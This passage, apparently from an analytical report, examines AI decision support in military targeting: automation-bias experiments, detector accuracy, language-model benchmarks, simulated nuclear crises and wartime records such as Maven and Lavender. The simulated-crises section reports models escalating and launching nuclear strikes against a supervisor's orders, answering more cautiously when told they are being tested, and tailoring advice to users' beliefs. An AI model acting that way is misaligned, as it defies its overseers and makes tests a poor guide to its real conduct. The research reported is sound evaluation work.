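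Lushenko takes the 2026 findings as evidence against the view that service members uncritically defer to machines. The findings are good evidence of what officers want from AI but weaker evidence of how they would behave, because an officer can sincerely prefer human control and still approve a recommendation without reading it after handling dozens of others that night. The students in Skitka's study followed their aid's mistakes even though they thought it was less reliable than it was.

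Officers may also support a system that they don't trust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls this a serious problem. They may do so because they expect an enemy to use the same technology, or because their superiors want it. A survey showing that officers distrust AI would then be little help in predicting whether they will use it.

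### Which remedies worked

In a second experiment, Skitka's team tested ways to reduce automation bias. The 144 students used the same simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and told another that they must. They gave a third group the same order and also told them about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

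Only the training about automation bias made a clear difference; the "Verify" prompt and a second person did not help. Students who had just received the training still followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 in the group told that they could check and 3.31 in the group told that they must. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick confirmed in their published account that the training did not reduce missed events. The many governments that now call for training against automation bias therefore have some experimental support, but only for reducing one of the two kinds of error.

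The second person's failure to help is the most worrying result for a headquarters, where a second signature is a traditional safeguard. Skitka notes that people often make less effort when they share a task. The co-pilots also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. A second officer in a real headquarters usually has other work too, so the test seems fair.

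These checks were also easy to skip, because a student who had been ordered to check could still press the button without doing so. A stricter design would withhold the approve button until the reviewer had opened the source image and recorded what was in it. The experiment didn't test this design, so its result is evidence against reminders and orders but doesn't show whether checks enforced by the software would work.

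Asking people to decide before they see the advice is another plausible remedy. Horowitz and Kahn had every participant do this, as did Kahn and colleagues, so neither experiment shows what difference it makes. Skitka's students saw the instruction before deciding and followed wrong instructions about 65% of the time, far more often than the cadets or the civilians. But they were doing a different task with their attention divided, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the order of events. Researchers could test the remedy directly and cheaply by running the aircraft experiment again and showing half of the participants the advice at the start.

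Explanations have a more mixed record. In the Israeli experiments they reduced aversion and, according to the researchers, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations. This helps when a recommendation is sound, but a persuasive explanation could also lead more people to accept a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which favours designs that make people verify advice independently, and warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A useful explanation would give the reviewer something to check, such as the date and source of each report.

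Cadets also responded to labels about testing. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, while the comparable civilians barely responded to the label. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of calibrated trust, but the two advisers were wrong equally often, so the label couldn't help anyone choose better. The cadets couldn't have known this, and it was reasonable for them to believe the label. Their response shows that officers will act on a statement about testing. Whether that is useful or dangerous depends on whether the tests match the conditions they face.

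The display may matter as much as the training. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Cummings and Guerlain propose listing the options without ranking them, which removes the recommendation that people might follow too readily. However, choosing from an unranked list is slower, and a commander with 300 options will still need some way to shorten it.

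### Time pressure and accurate machines

Military staffs want AI most when they are short of time, but evidence on how time pressure affects its use is limited. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues expected missile planners to rely more on automation when rushed. The planners used it significantly more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how they solved the problem. Using a tool more often under pressure can be sensible if people still check its output.

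In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds hid more of the aircraft and also allowed less time, so the effect of haste alone isn't clear. None of these experiments gave trained reviewers fourteen minutes for some targets and three for others, so the earlier calculation of review time was guessing when it assumed that the share of errors caught falls from 80% to 50%. The guess is reasonable, given that Skitka's students caught only 35% of the wrong instructions while they were busy with the joystick.

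People have less reason to keep checking an aid when they rarely find a mistake. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

A more accurate system can let fewer errors through even when its reviewers are less careful. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and is right 90% of the time, and reviewers catch 70% of its 100 mistakes, so 30 get through. A second system is right 98% of the time, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch only 40% of its 20 mistakes, so 12 get through. Because these reviewers remove only 8 mistakes instead of 70, a commander might conclude that they are hardly worth keeping. If the staff also responds to the second system's success by accepting 5,000 recommendations instead of 1,000, 60 mistakes get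 through, twice as many as with the less accurate system.

A headquarters could measure its errors of commission by planting false targets in its exercises. To measure errors of omission, it would also need to hide some real targets from the software and see whether anyone found them.

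## Tests of the AI's own accuracy

A headquarters also needs to know how good its software's advice is before anyone reads it. Maven and similar systems combine several kinds of program, and a good score for one is little evidence that the others are accurate. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a flaw criticized in one type of military AI may not exist in another. Some programs are also easier to test than others. Engineers can score an image detector against photographs whose contents somebody has already checked. But they can't score a forecast until the enemy acts, and there may be no single right answer for a staff plan.

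### Image detection

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book, recounts that special operators in Somalia found Project Maven's first detectors useless and disconnected them. The operators later found some use for them, and during one raid an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of the detections were wrong.

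Pentagon figures reported in 2024 were better, but the software was still less accurate than people. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. However, the analysts could look at far less footage than the software.

Those numbers are now out of date, and newer ones are hard to find. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no accuracy figure. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which builds the detectors, claims "high accuracy" for them on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency has invited companies to put their detectors through a 90-day validation process. This is a sensible step,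 but a passing result will help commanders only if they know what the test contained.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road and 20 of them are missile launchers. A detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles. It raises 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its alarms are right.

The same detector classifies 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. A program that never flagged anything would score 98%, because 980 of the vehicles aren't launchers. An honest report must include at least recall, the share of launchers found, and precision, the share of alarms that are right. Precision depends on where the detector is used.

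| Place | Enemy targets among 1,000 objects | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public road | 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Military depot | 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| Sea zone that civilians have left | 800 | 720 | 10 | 99% |

The last row resembles an argument that officials have made to Manson, who describes it in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). They expect that in a war over the western Pacific, civilian ships would have had time to leave a stretch of sea, so an imperfect detector would be good enough. The arithmetic supports this only if the civilians have left; otherwise, the results for the sea zone would be closer to those for the road.

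Detectors usually attach a score to each alarm, and an officer will read a score of 80% as a four-in-five chance that the alarm is real. A detector is calibrated if that reading is correct, meaning that about 80 of every 100 alarms scored at 80% are real. It can lose its calibration where launchers are less common, even if the pictures look the same. If engineers set the scores at the depot, where 82% of alarms are right, an officer at the roadside would see much the same scores on alarms that are right 27% of the time. To correct the scores, someone would have to estimate how common launchers are on the road, which is part of the information the detector is meant to provide.

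Engineers can also make the detector stricter. If it flagged only 1% of ordinary vehicles but found 70% of the launchers, it would raise 14 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so 59% of its alarms would be correct. But it would miss six launchers instead of two. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a benchmark can't measure.

### Snow, decoys and old records

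The pictures can also change. Manson told Bateman that when the 18th Airborne Corps began helping Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models weren't adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. Staff collected more satellite images, called Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, and had models retrained overnight. The detectors began finding the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, which was an unusually good source of training examples because it was on an open road.

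Moving a detector to different hardware can be just as disruptive. Manson reports that engineers adapted Maven's models, which were trained to find things such as tanks in satellite images, to run on drones and recognise Chinese warships. The models sometimes recognised a destroyer, but the effort partly failed because they were hard to fit to many types of drone and the algorithms arrived late.

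An enemy will try to fool the detector. Suppose it parks 40 convincing dummy launchers along the road, and the detector flags them as often as real ones. That adds 36 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are correct falls from 27% to 17%. If nets over the real launchers also halve the detector's chance of finding them, only 9 of its 94 alarms are correct and it misses 11 real launchers. A test on last year's photographs would not show this drop in accuracy, because the enemy hadn't yet responded to the detector. CSET lists deception among the causes of skewed military data, alongside uneven sensor coverage. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any test of Maven against decoys or camouflage.

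A detector can also identify everything in an image correctly while the database records about those objects are years out of date. On the first day of the US war with Iran in 2026, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images found the building once lay inside a neighbouring military compound, until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. That history doesn't establish what caused the strike, but it shows how a record could go out of date, because an entry marking the building as part of a base would once have been correct. An image model's test score would not measure the accuracy of that entry, so testers would have to check a sample of the database's records separately against recent evidence.

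### Fusion and prediction

Fusion can turn moderate errors in several detectors into a large one. With the original detection rate of 90% and false alarm rate of 5%, a fusion program would use a likelihood ratio of 18 (90% divided by 5%) in Bayes' rule. If snow cuts the detection rate to 50% and doubles the false alarm rate to 10%, the true ratio is 5.

If the program keeps using 18, it will report a 27% chance that a flagged vehicle on the road is a launcher, when the right figure is 9%. An officer would probably ask for more evidence in either case. But if a second, independent detector has deteriorated in the same way and also flags the vehicle, the program will report 87% when the right figure is 34%, and the officer may now approve a strike. To expose the problem, testers would need to run the whole chain in snow, with vehicles whose identity they knew, because testing each detector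 in clear weather would miss it. Published tests of that kind seem to be very scarce.

Predictions are even harder to test. CSET distinguishes forecasts based on physical laws from forecasts about people, for which there are no accurate models and little directly observed data. A program can calculate when a truck at a steady speed will reach a bridge, but it can't calculate in the same way whether the driver will be ordered to turn round, and more computing power doesn't make that order observable.

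The US military tried forecasting insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with a system called Raven Sentry. *Raven Sentry*, an account published by the Army War College, describes how the system used environmental factors, open-source imagery, news reports and social media posts to predict which areas were at risk, and how analysts then looked more closely at those areas. Suppose the system warns about a district, the commander sends patrols, and no attack comes. The forecast may have been wrong, or the patrols may have deterred the attackers. Testers could avoid this ambiguity by withholding some warnings until afterwards, but soldiers might need those warnings. They could test the system safely on old data, provided it hadn't already learned from the events it was being tested on.

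### Language models as staff planners

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed public test of language models on staff work. Planning experts wrote ten invented crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Twenty models had to write a mission analysis, the brief in which a staff defines its problem before proposing any courses of action. The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and another language model checked each brief against them.

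The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Briefs from the models in the main comparison included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that needed several documents, and 33% of those that the writer had to infer. The models were good at repeating the limits on an operation but weak at working out what the commander would need to know before deciding.

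About six in ten of the missing points were left out entirely, and fewer than 2% of failures clearly involved incorrect or unsupported content. One packet, about a crisis in Cuba, named seven partner governments in a table. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times but wrote only of "willing regional partners". An officer reading that brief would find no false sentence and could discover the omission only by going back to the packet, which the brief was meant to save them from doing.

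Each brief also made, on average, three to five of the specific mistakes the experts had listed, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. In the part of the brief that sets out known facts, models made 44% of the listed mistakes. That rate is worrying for software that summarises intelligence, because the next reader may never learn that a report was unconfirmed.

The 62% figure calls for caution. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs by human staffs to compare it with, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. A hurried staff might score lower. The models also had a limit of 3,000 words, or about 24 words for each of the roughly 126 requirements in an average crisis. Removing the limit raised GPT-6 Astra's weighted score by about 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, so the limit explains part of the gap but not most of it. Experts also disagree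 about what counts as a pass. Four planners graded the same 190 items and split evenly on 26 of them. The grading model agreed with the majority on 78% of the rest.

Safety filters caused a different kind of failure. Claude Fable 5.1's filter cut off nine briefs mid-sentence, with no refusal message, including every brief the model attempted on one of the crises. A staff that had come to depend on the model would have discovered this during a crisis, when it needed the briefs.

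Two other benchmarks deal with the law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations, and reports critical gaps. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 disguised scenarios from wars since 1945. Some versions of the scenarios left out up to 80% of the tactical information, and others added contradictory intelligence. Small models that could run on a vehicle's own computer broke the law in nearly 70% of cases at worst, while the leading closed models mostly complied. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed information or compressed models to fit cheaper hardware. Asking models to reason in writing before answering reduced violations.

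This is useful for a force that plans to run a small model at the front because it can't count on a link to a data centre. The comparison between open and closed models is less reliable. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised, but could run their stricter check only on open models. Some of the closed models' advantage may come from training data that included the outcomes of the battles.

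None of these benchmarks measures how readily a model agrees with its user, which matters in an organisation where people give orders. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues showing that models adjust their answers to users' beliefs. Researchers could easily design a military test for this by giving a model the same packet twice, once with a note that the commander expects an attack in the north and once with a note that he expects it in the south, and comparing the two assessments.

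### Simulated crises

Other researchers have tested how models behave when they are given power. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for imaginary nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed some initial escalation and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful ones were more common. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar behaviour from 12 later models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extended Rivera's design to also measure legal and moral risk.

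In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games. Each model predicted its opponent's move before choosing its own. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The available moves included eight concessions, from a minor one to surrender, but no model chose any of them.

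GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. This matters to armed forces that want fast advice, although Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the time limit may not be the whole cause.

Two other studies tested GPT-5.2, and its results differed so much between them that they reflect the tests more than the model.

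| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state against a rival, over as many as 40 turns | 64% of plays |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Advise a player who can launch without any retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |

A long game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons, which explains some of the gap between the first two rows. The instructions probably explain much of the rest. The prompt in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes an academic game in which the model's leaders expect it to win, and doesn't mention civilians. Launching is the best move in that game, so a person might launch too.

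The middle row comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied which country had the lead role, and collected about 380,000 answers. Models rarely recommended using nuclear weapons but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of crisis answers. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24% of those prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which a commander who asked only once could not know.

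The answers also varied with the country being advised. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, since the two states have different nuclear policies and a good adviser would take those policies into account.

Other changes are harder to defend because the military situation stayed the same. When Touchent's player was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. Telling it to reason in English raised the rate to 93%, and telling it to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, brought it down to 37%.

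Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 21. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7, and every model's score went down. The models also gave less weight to the war's chance of success. This complicates safety testing, because a model may behave more cautiously when it knows it is being tested. However, the sentence also mentions human values, which a model could reasonably take as a hint about what to consider. Chupilkin notes that his design can't separate the two effects, and he doesn't accuse the models of deception.

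These simulations show well that advice is fragile, but they can't reliably predict how often a real system would give bad advice, because a staff's software works with real documents and its own instructions, and a person can ask it a second question. Jensen and colleagues' five options also left out choices a diplomat would consider first. When the researchers let models reject the list in a sample of arms-control questions, the models rejected it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. Comparisons with humans are rare. Jensen and colleagues cite one by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

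The tested models are also ageing. GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4 models in the nuclear studies are well behind today's best. Chupilkin tested more recent models, and the most recent are MA-Bench's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, though both now have successors. Results for old models may still matter to armed forces, which can't always change models quickly. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that connecting a new model to classified systems takes a lot of work.

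### Testing people and software together

CSET recommends judging the operator and the software as a single system, in the setting where they will work. The Air Force's DASH trials had the right participants for this, but the published results mostly describe the software. A fuller test would give the same problem to a staff without the software, to the software alone, and to a staff using it. The organisers would include decoys, bad weather and some outdated records, and would know which vehicles were really launchers.

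The road example shows why the combined result matters. Suppose reviewers check the detector's 67 alarms, rejecting 80% of the false ones and mistakenly rejecting 10% of the real ones. They would approve about 16 launchers and 10 other vehicles, so even with careful reviewers, 38% of the approved targets would be wrong. The team would also miss about four launchers, two that the detector never flagged and two that the reviewers rejected.

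Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions one after another: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If the reviewers in the example worked like that, they would approve all 49 false alarms. The detector's score would be the same for both teams, so only a test that counts final approvals could reveal the difference.

The results of such a test also go out of date. CSET wants units that use this software to renew their certification regularly, and commanders to specify when and where the units may use it. Replacing the detector in an update would be another reason to repeat the test.

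## Records of use in war

Armed forces have now used AI decision support in several wars, and they hold most of the evidence of how well it worked. Outsiders have to combine several kinds of sources, each useful for different questions. Official statements are usually the best guide to how many targets a force hit, because nobody else has the logs, but officials want the campaign to look effective. Leaks and interviews are almost the only way to learn how officers treated a program's advice, though they cover only a few people's experience. Satellite images can show that a building is gone, but not whether a person or a program first proposed the strike. Casualty records don't show this either, and they miss deaths that nobody reported.

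### Delta and Svod

Delta is the Ukrainian armed forces' common operating picture. Volunteers began building it after Russia's first invasion in 2014, and the defence ministry later took it over. A scout who sees a tank can enter its position on a tablet, and other units then see it on their own maps. Delta also takes in drone video, satellite images and reports that civilians send by phone. In 2025 Russia was still testing Svod, a system with a similar purpose. Its developers intend it to combine satellite, aerial and electronic reconnaissance for commanders.

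Both systems mainly give their users a shared picture of the battlefield. AI can add to that picture, for instance by spotting vehicles in video, but a shared map would be useful without AI. Most public claims about how well the systems work come from the governments that run them.

American use of Maven in support of Ukraine is somewhat better documented. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, reports that Ukrainian forces received a "basic" version with mixed results, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys hindered it. Manson describes another use in an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). She says American staff used social media posts to judge whether people in parts of Ukraine were losing the will to fight, and used the answers to advise on where Ukraine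 should send scarce troops and munitions. In her view the technology still wasn't good enough, but its supporters in the Pentagon could point to Ukraine to argue that Maven Smart System was really helpful.

It is very hard to say how much any of this software changed the course of the war, because Ukraine also received Western weapons and intelligence and, by Manson's count, produced four million drones in a single year. Russia was meanwhile improving its own reconnaissance and drones.

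### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used at least two AI tools to propose targets in Gaza. The Gospel mainly proposed buildings and other structures, while Lavender scored people on their apparent links to Hamas and other armed groups.

In 2023, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new targeting system had produced 100 in a day, about half of which were attacked. His comparison is unusually helpful because it separates the targets the system proposed from those Israel struck. But he was speaking about fighting in 2021, and he was praising a unit set up under his own command.

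The best-known account of Lavender is by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for the magazine *+972* in April 2024. They said that Lavender had at one point marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. Airwars quotes one officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target, dealt with dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to Abraham, officers often checked only that the target was a man. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of full-time work.

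Abraham also reported an error rate of about 10%, based on a manual check of several hundred names early in the war. Applied to the whole list, that rate would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. That estimate depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant, and on whether the names they checked resembled those added later, when the army may have changed its criteria. The rate also applies to names rather than strikes, since Israel didn't attack everyone on the list, and an attack on a correctly identified man at home could still kill his family.

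The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts must verify each target independently. In December 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that a Lavender prediction needed two pieces of supporting human intelligence before the war, and that the army cut this to one when the war began. This rule does not fully match either account. A soldier told the newspaper that some troops had attacked people without any supporting human intelligence. The military replied that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate.

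These accounts could all be partly true, because practice may have varied between units and from month to month. A 20-second review would be much less alarming if another analyst had already spent an hour on the same person. The Israeli officer's statement is strong evidence that some reviews were a formality, since he was describing his own work and had no obvious reason to understate his own role. But his statement can't establish how many of his colleagues worked the same way, and Israel hasn't released the review logs that could.

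### Strike rates in Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest known use of AI decision support. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count from 8 April of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial-base targets. The White House said all were legitimate military targets, but news organisations documented the destruction of civilian sites, including the school in Minab.

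Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools were sifting "vast amounts of data in seconds". He didn't name the system, but Manson and Klare both report that it was Maven. As Klare describes it, commanders could have Maven list targets of a given type, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. After a strike, it could use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes.

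It is unknown how many of the 13,000 targets were first suggested by a machine. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts the number of strikes at 13,500 and asserts that Maven supported almost all of them. It links to a Reuters story for the total, but that story dates from 20 March, only three weeks into the campaign, so the total must have come from somewhere else. "Supported" is also vague, since it would cover a target that analysts had chosen years earlier and an officer merely looked up on Maven's map.

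CSIS calls the first-day total a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven Smart System, but doesn't say how it arrived at the earlier rate. Its article also cites an anonymous NGA official, quoted in Manson's book, who said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a further fivefold gain. Central Command reported a tenfold gain to GAO, also with no starting figure. It isn't clear whether the three tenfold figures were measured separately or repeat the same claim.

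The claim of 5,000 targets a day seems to come from the same small group of people. GZERO Media (2026), reporting an interview with Manson, put Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, the same fivefold gain the official described. The 18th Airborne Corps also gave GAO the 5,000 figure, but only as something it hoped better AI would make possible. No public record shows any force coming near 5,000 targets in a day.

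Other figures have also become more favorable as they were repeated. In earlier accounts of the Scarlet Dragon comparison, 20 people matched 2,000, and 1,000 decisions an hour was an Army goal. In a 2026 account citing Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, a former director of the NGA, Airwars said that the 20 people exceeded the 2,000 and that Maven could already handle 1,000 decisions an hour. The software may have improved that much in the meantime, but nobody has published a measurement that shows it.

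The figures also count different things:

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a day, Gaza, 2021 | Kochavi | Targets proposed, about half of them struck |
| 37,000 people, Gaza | Israeli officers | People marked as suspected militants |
| 55 a day, US corps | The corps, to auditors | Targets processed in a real operation |
| 5,000 a day, Maven | Manson, in GZERO Media | Targets the system could process |
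| Over 1,000 in a day, Iran | CSIS | Targets struck |
| Over 13,000 in 38 days, Iran | White House | Targets struck |

A processed target may be one that an officer reviewed and rejected. None of these figures shows how many proposals officers approved and how many they rejected, which would be the most useful data for judging whether their review had any effect.

After the first day of the Iran campaign, the United States struck about 12,000 targets in 37 days, or about 324 a day. That is a third of the first day's rate and about 6% of the 5,000 that Maven can supposedly process. So for most of the campaign, something other than Maven's claimed capacity must have limited the pace. The most likely limits are aircraft, munitions and a shrinking supply of targets worth hitting. The first day of a planned war also draws on lists that staffs have compiled over months or years, so it is a poor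 test of how fast they can find new targets. Manson herself told Hendrix that the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

Still, an Airwars analysis found that the campaign hit far more sites in its first days than any other recent American or Israeli campaign. Software may well have let a smaller staff prepare and update the target lists. Manson reports that Central Command claims AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but Central Command hasn't explained which processes or how often.

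### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to find out whether Maven reduced harm to civilians concerns the much smaller campaign in Somalia, where the United States has fought the armed group al-Shabaab for many years. By Manson's account, Maven's detection software reached American special forces at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, compared the reported strikes in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. The Intercept published the results on 18 November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The first three rows below give the counts as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them.

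| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates say AI does. The counts support this conclusion, but they don't show that Maven made strikes more dangerous, and Shabibi doesn't claim that they do.

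Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for the other 19. The change in the rate could easily be due to chance. The comparison is between one in seven of the 64 earlier strikes (about 9) and one in five of the 153 later ones (about 31). If the risk to civilians in each strike had stayed the same, a gap at least that wide would still appear roughly a quarter of the time.

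Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump also loosened the American rules for strikes by declaring part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules also let more junior commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* recounts an earlier loosening in 2016, when the Obama administration allowed strikes to protect American and African troops. Both rule changes came before December 2017, so the "before" period already includes both stricter and looser rules.

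The increase in strikes could be a rival explanation to Maven, since looser rules permit more strikes whatever software a staff uses. But Maven was meant to help staff find more targets and act on them sooner, and Shabibi points out that strikes would be expected to rise if it worked. If Maven did contribute to the increase, some of the 35 deaths would be an effect of it even if each strike was as careful as before. Comparing two periods can't show how much of the increase came from the rules and how much from the software.

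The strikes in Somalia may also have relied little on Maven at first, because operators there soon disconnected the early detectors. Manson told Hendrix that the software examined each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and that it marked far too many things. Project Maven had to send someone to work beside the analysts and adjust the software before they would try it again. Manson called the technology "extremely shonky for years after that". The study's "after" period may therefore include strikes that had little to do with AI, which makes the study a weak test of both the benefits and the dangers.

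The casualty data also has problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the pre-2019 information, so the people collecting it changed in the middle of the "after" period. The same page estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed at least 91 civilians since 2007, but the study's minimum for just four of those years is 104. The study must have used newer data or a different definition, perhaps one that includes strikes less firmly attributed to the United States.

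The Intercept's article doesn't include the Pentagon's response. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The company offered no figures for Somalia.

Africa Command had earlier acknowledged far fewer civilian deaths than Airwars counted. The Intercept (2020) reported that, as of February 2020, the command acknowledged only two civilian deaths in Somalia from more than a decade of strikes and raids, those of a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, which alleged that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command may have had good reasons to reject some of those reports, and local accounts can mistake fighters for civilians, but a total of two deaths for the whole campaign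 is still hard to believe.

### Linking a death to a recommendation

Studies like Shabibi's have to compare whole periods because the United States doesn't disclose which strikes used AI, and may not always know. In February 2024 American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find them. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When a spokesperson was asked in 2026 whether AI had played a part, they first said there was no indication of it at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those Moore had described.

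Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. The assessments are meant to determine whether the harm happened, so even a thorough one could leave out whether a program proposed the target, what evidence it displayed and how long anyone looked at that evidence.

Even when AI is known to have detected a target, the cause of a death can remain uncertain. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and the mistake was in identifying its occupants,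 although the attack might not have happened without the detection.

The records are better evidence about tempo. They show that forces equipped with these systems can propose very large numbers of targets and, at least for a day, strike more than a thousand. AI probably contributes to that pace, since officials and sceptical reporters agree that it saves staff a lot of work. How much it contributes is unknown, because no comparable force fought the same campaign without it.

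The link between tempo and the outcome of a war is weaker still. In April, Manson observed that the United States had not yet achieved its stated aims in Iran despite the huge number of targets struck, and she cited former defence secretary James Mattis's remark that targetry is no substitute for strategy. That doesn't mean the software failed, since a system can find every radar station on a list without helping anyone decide whether destroying them will change the enemy's mind.

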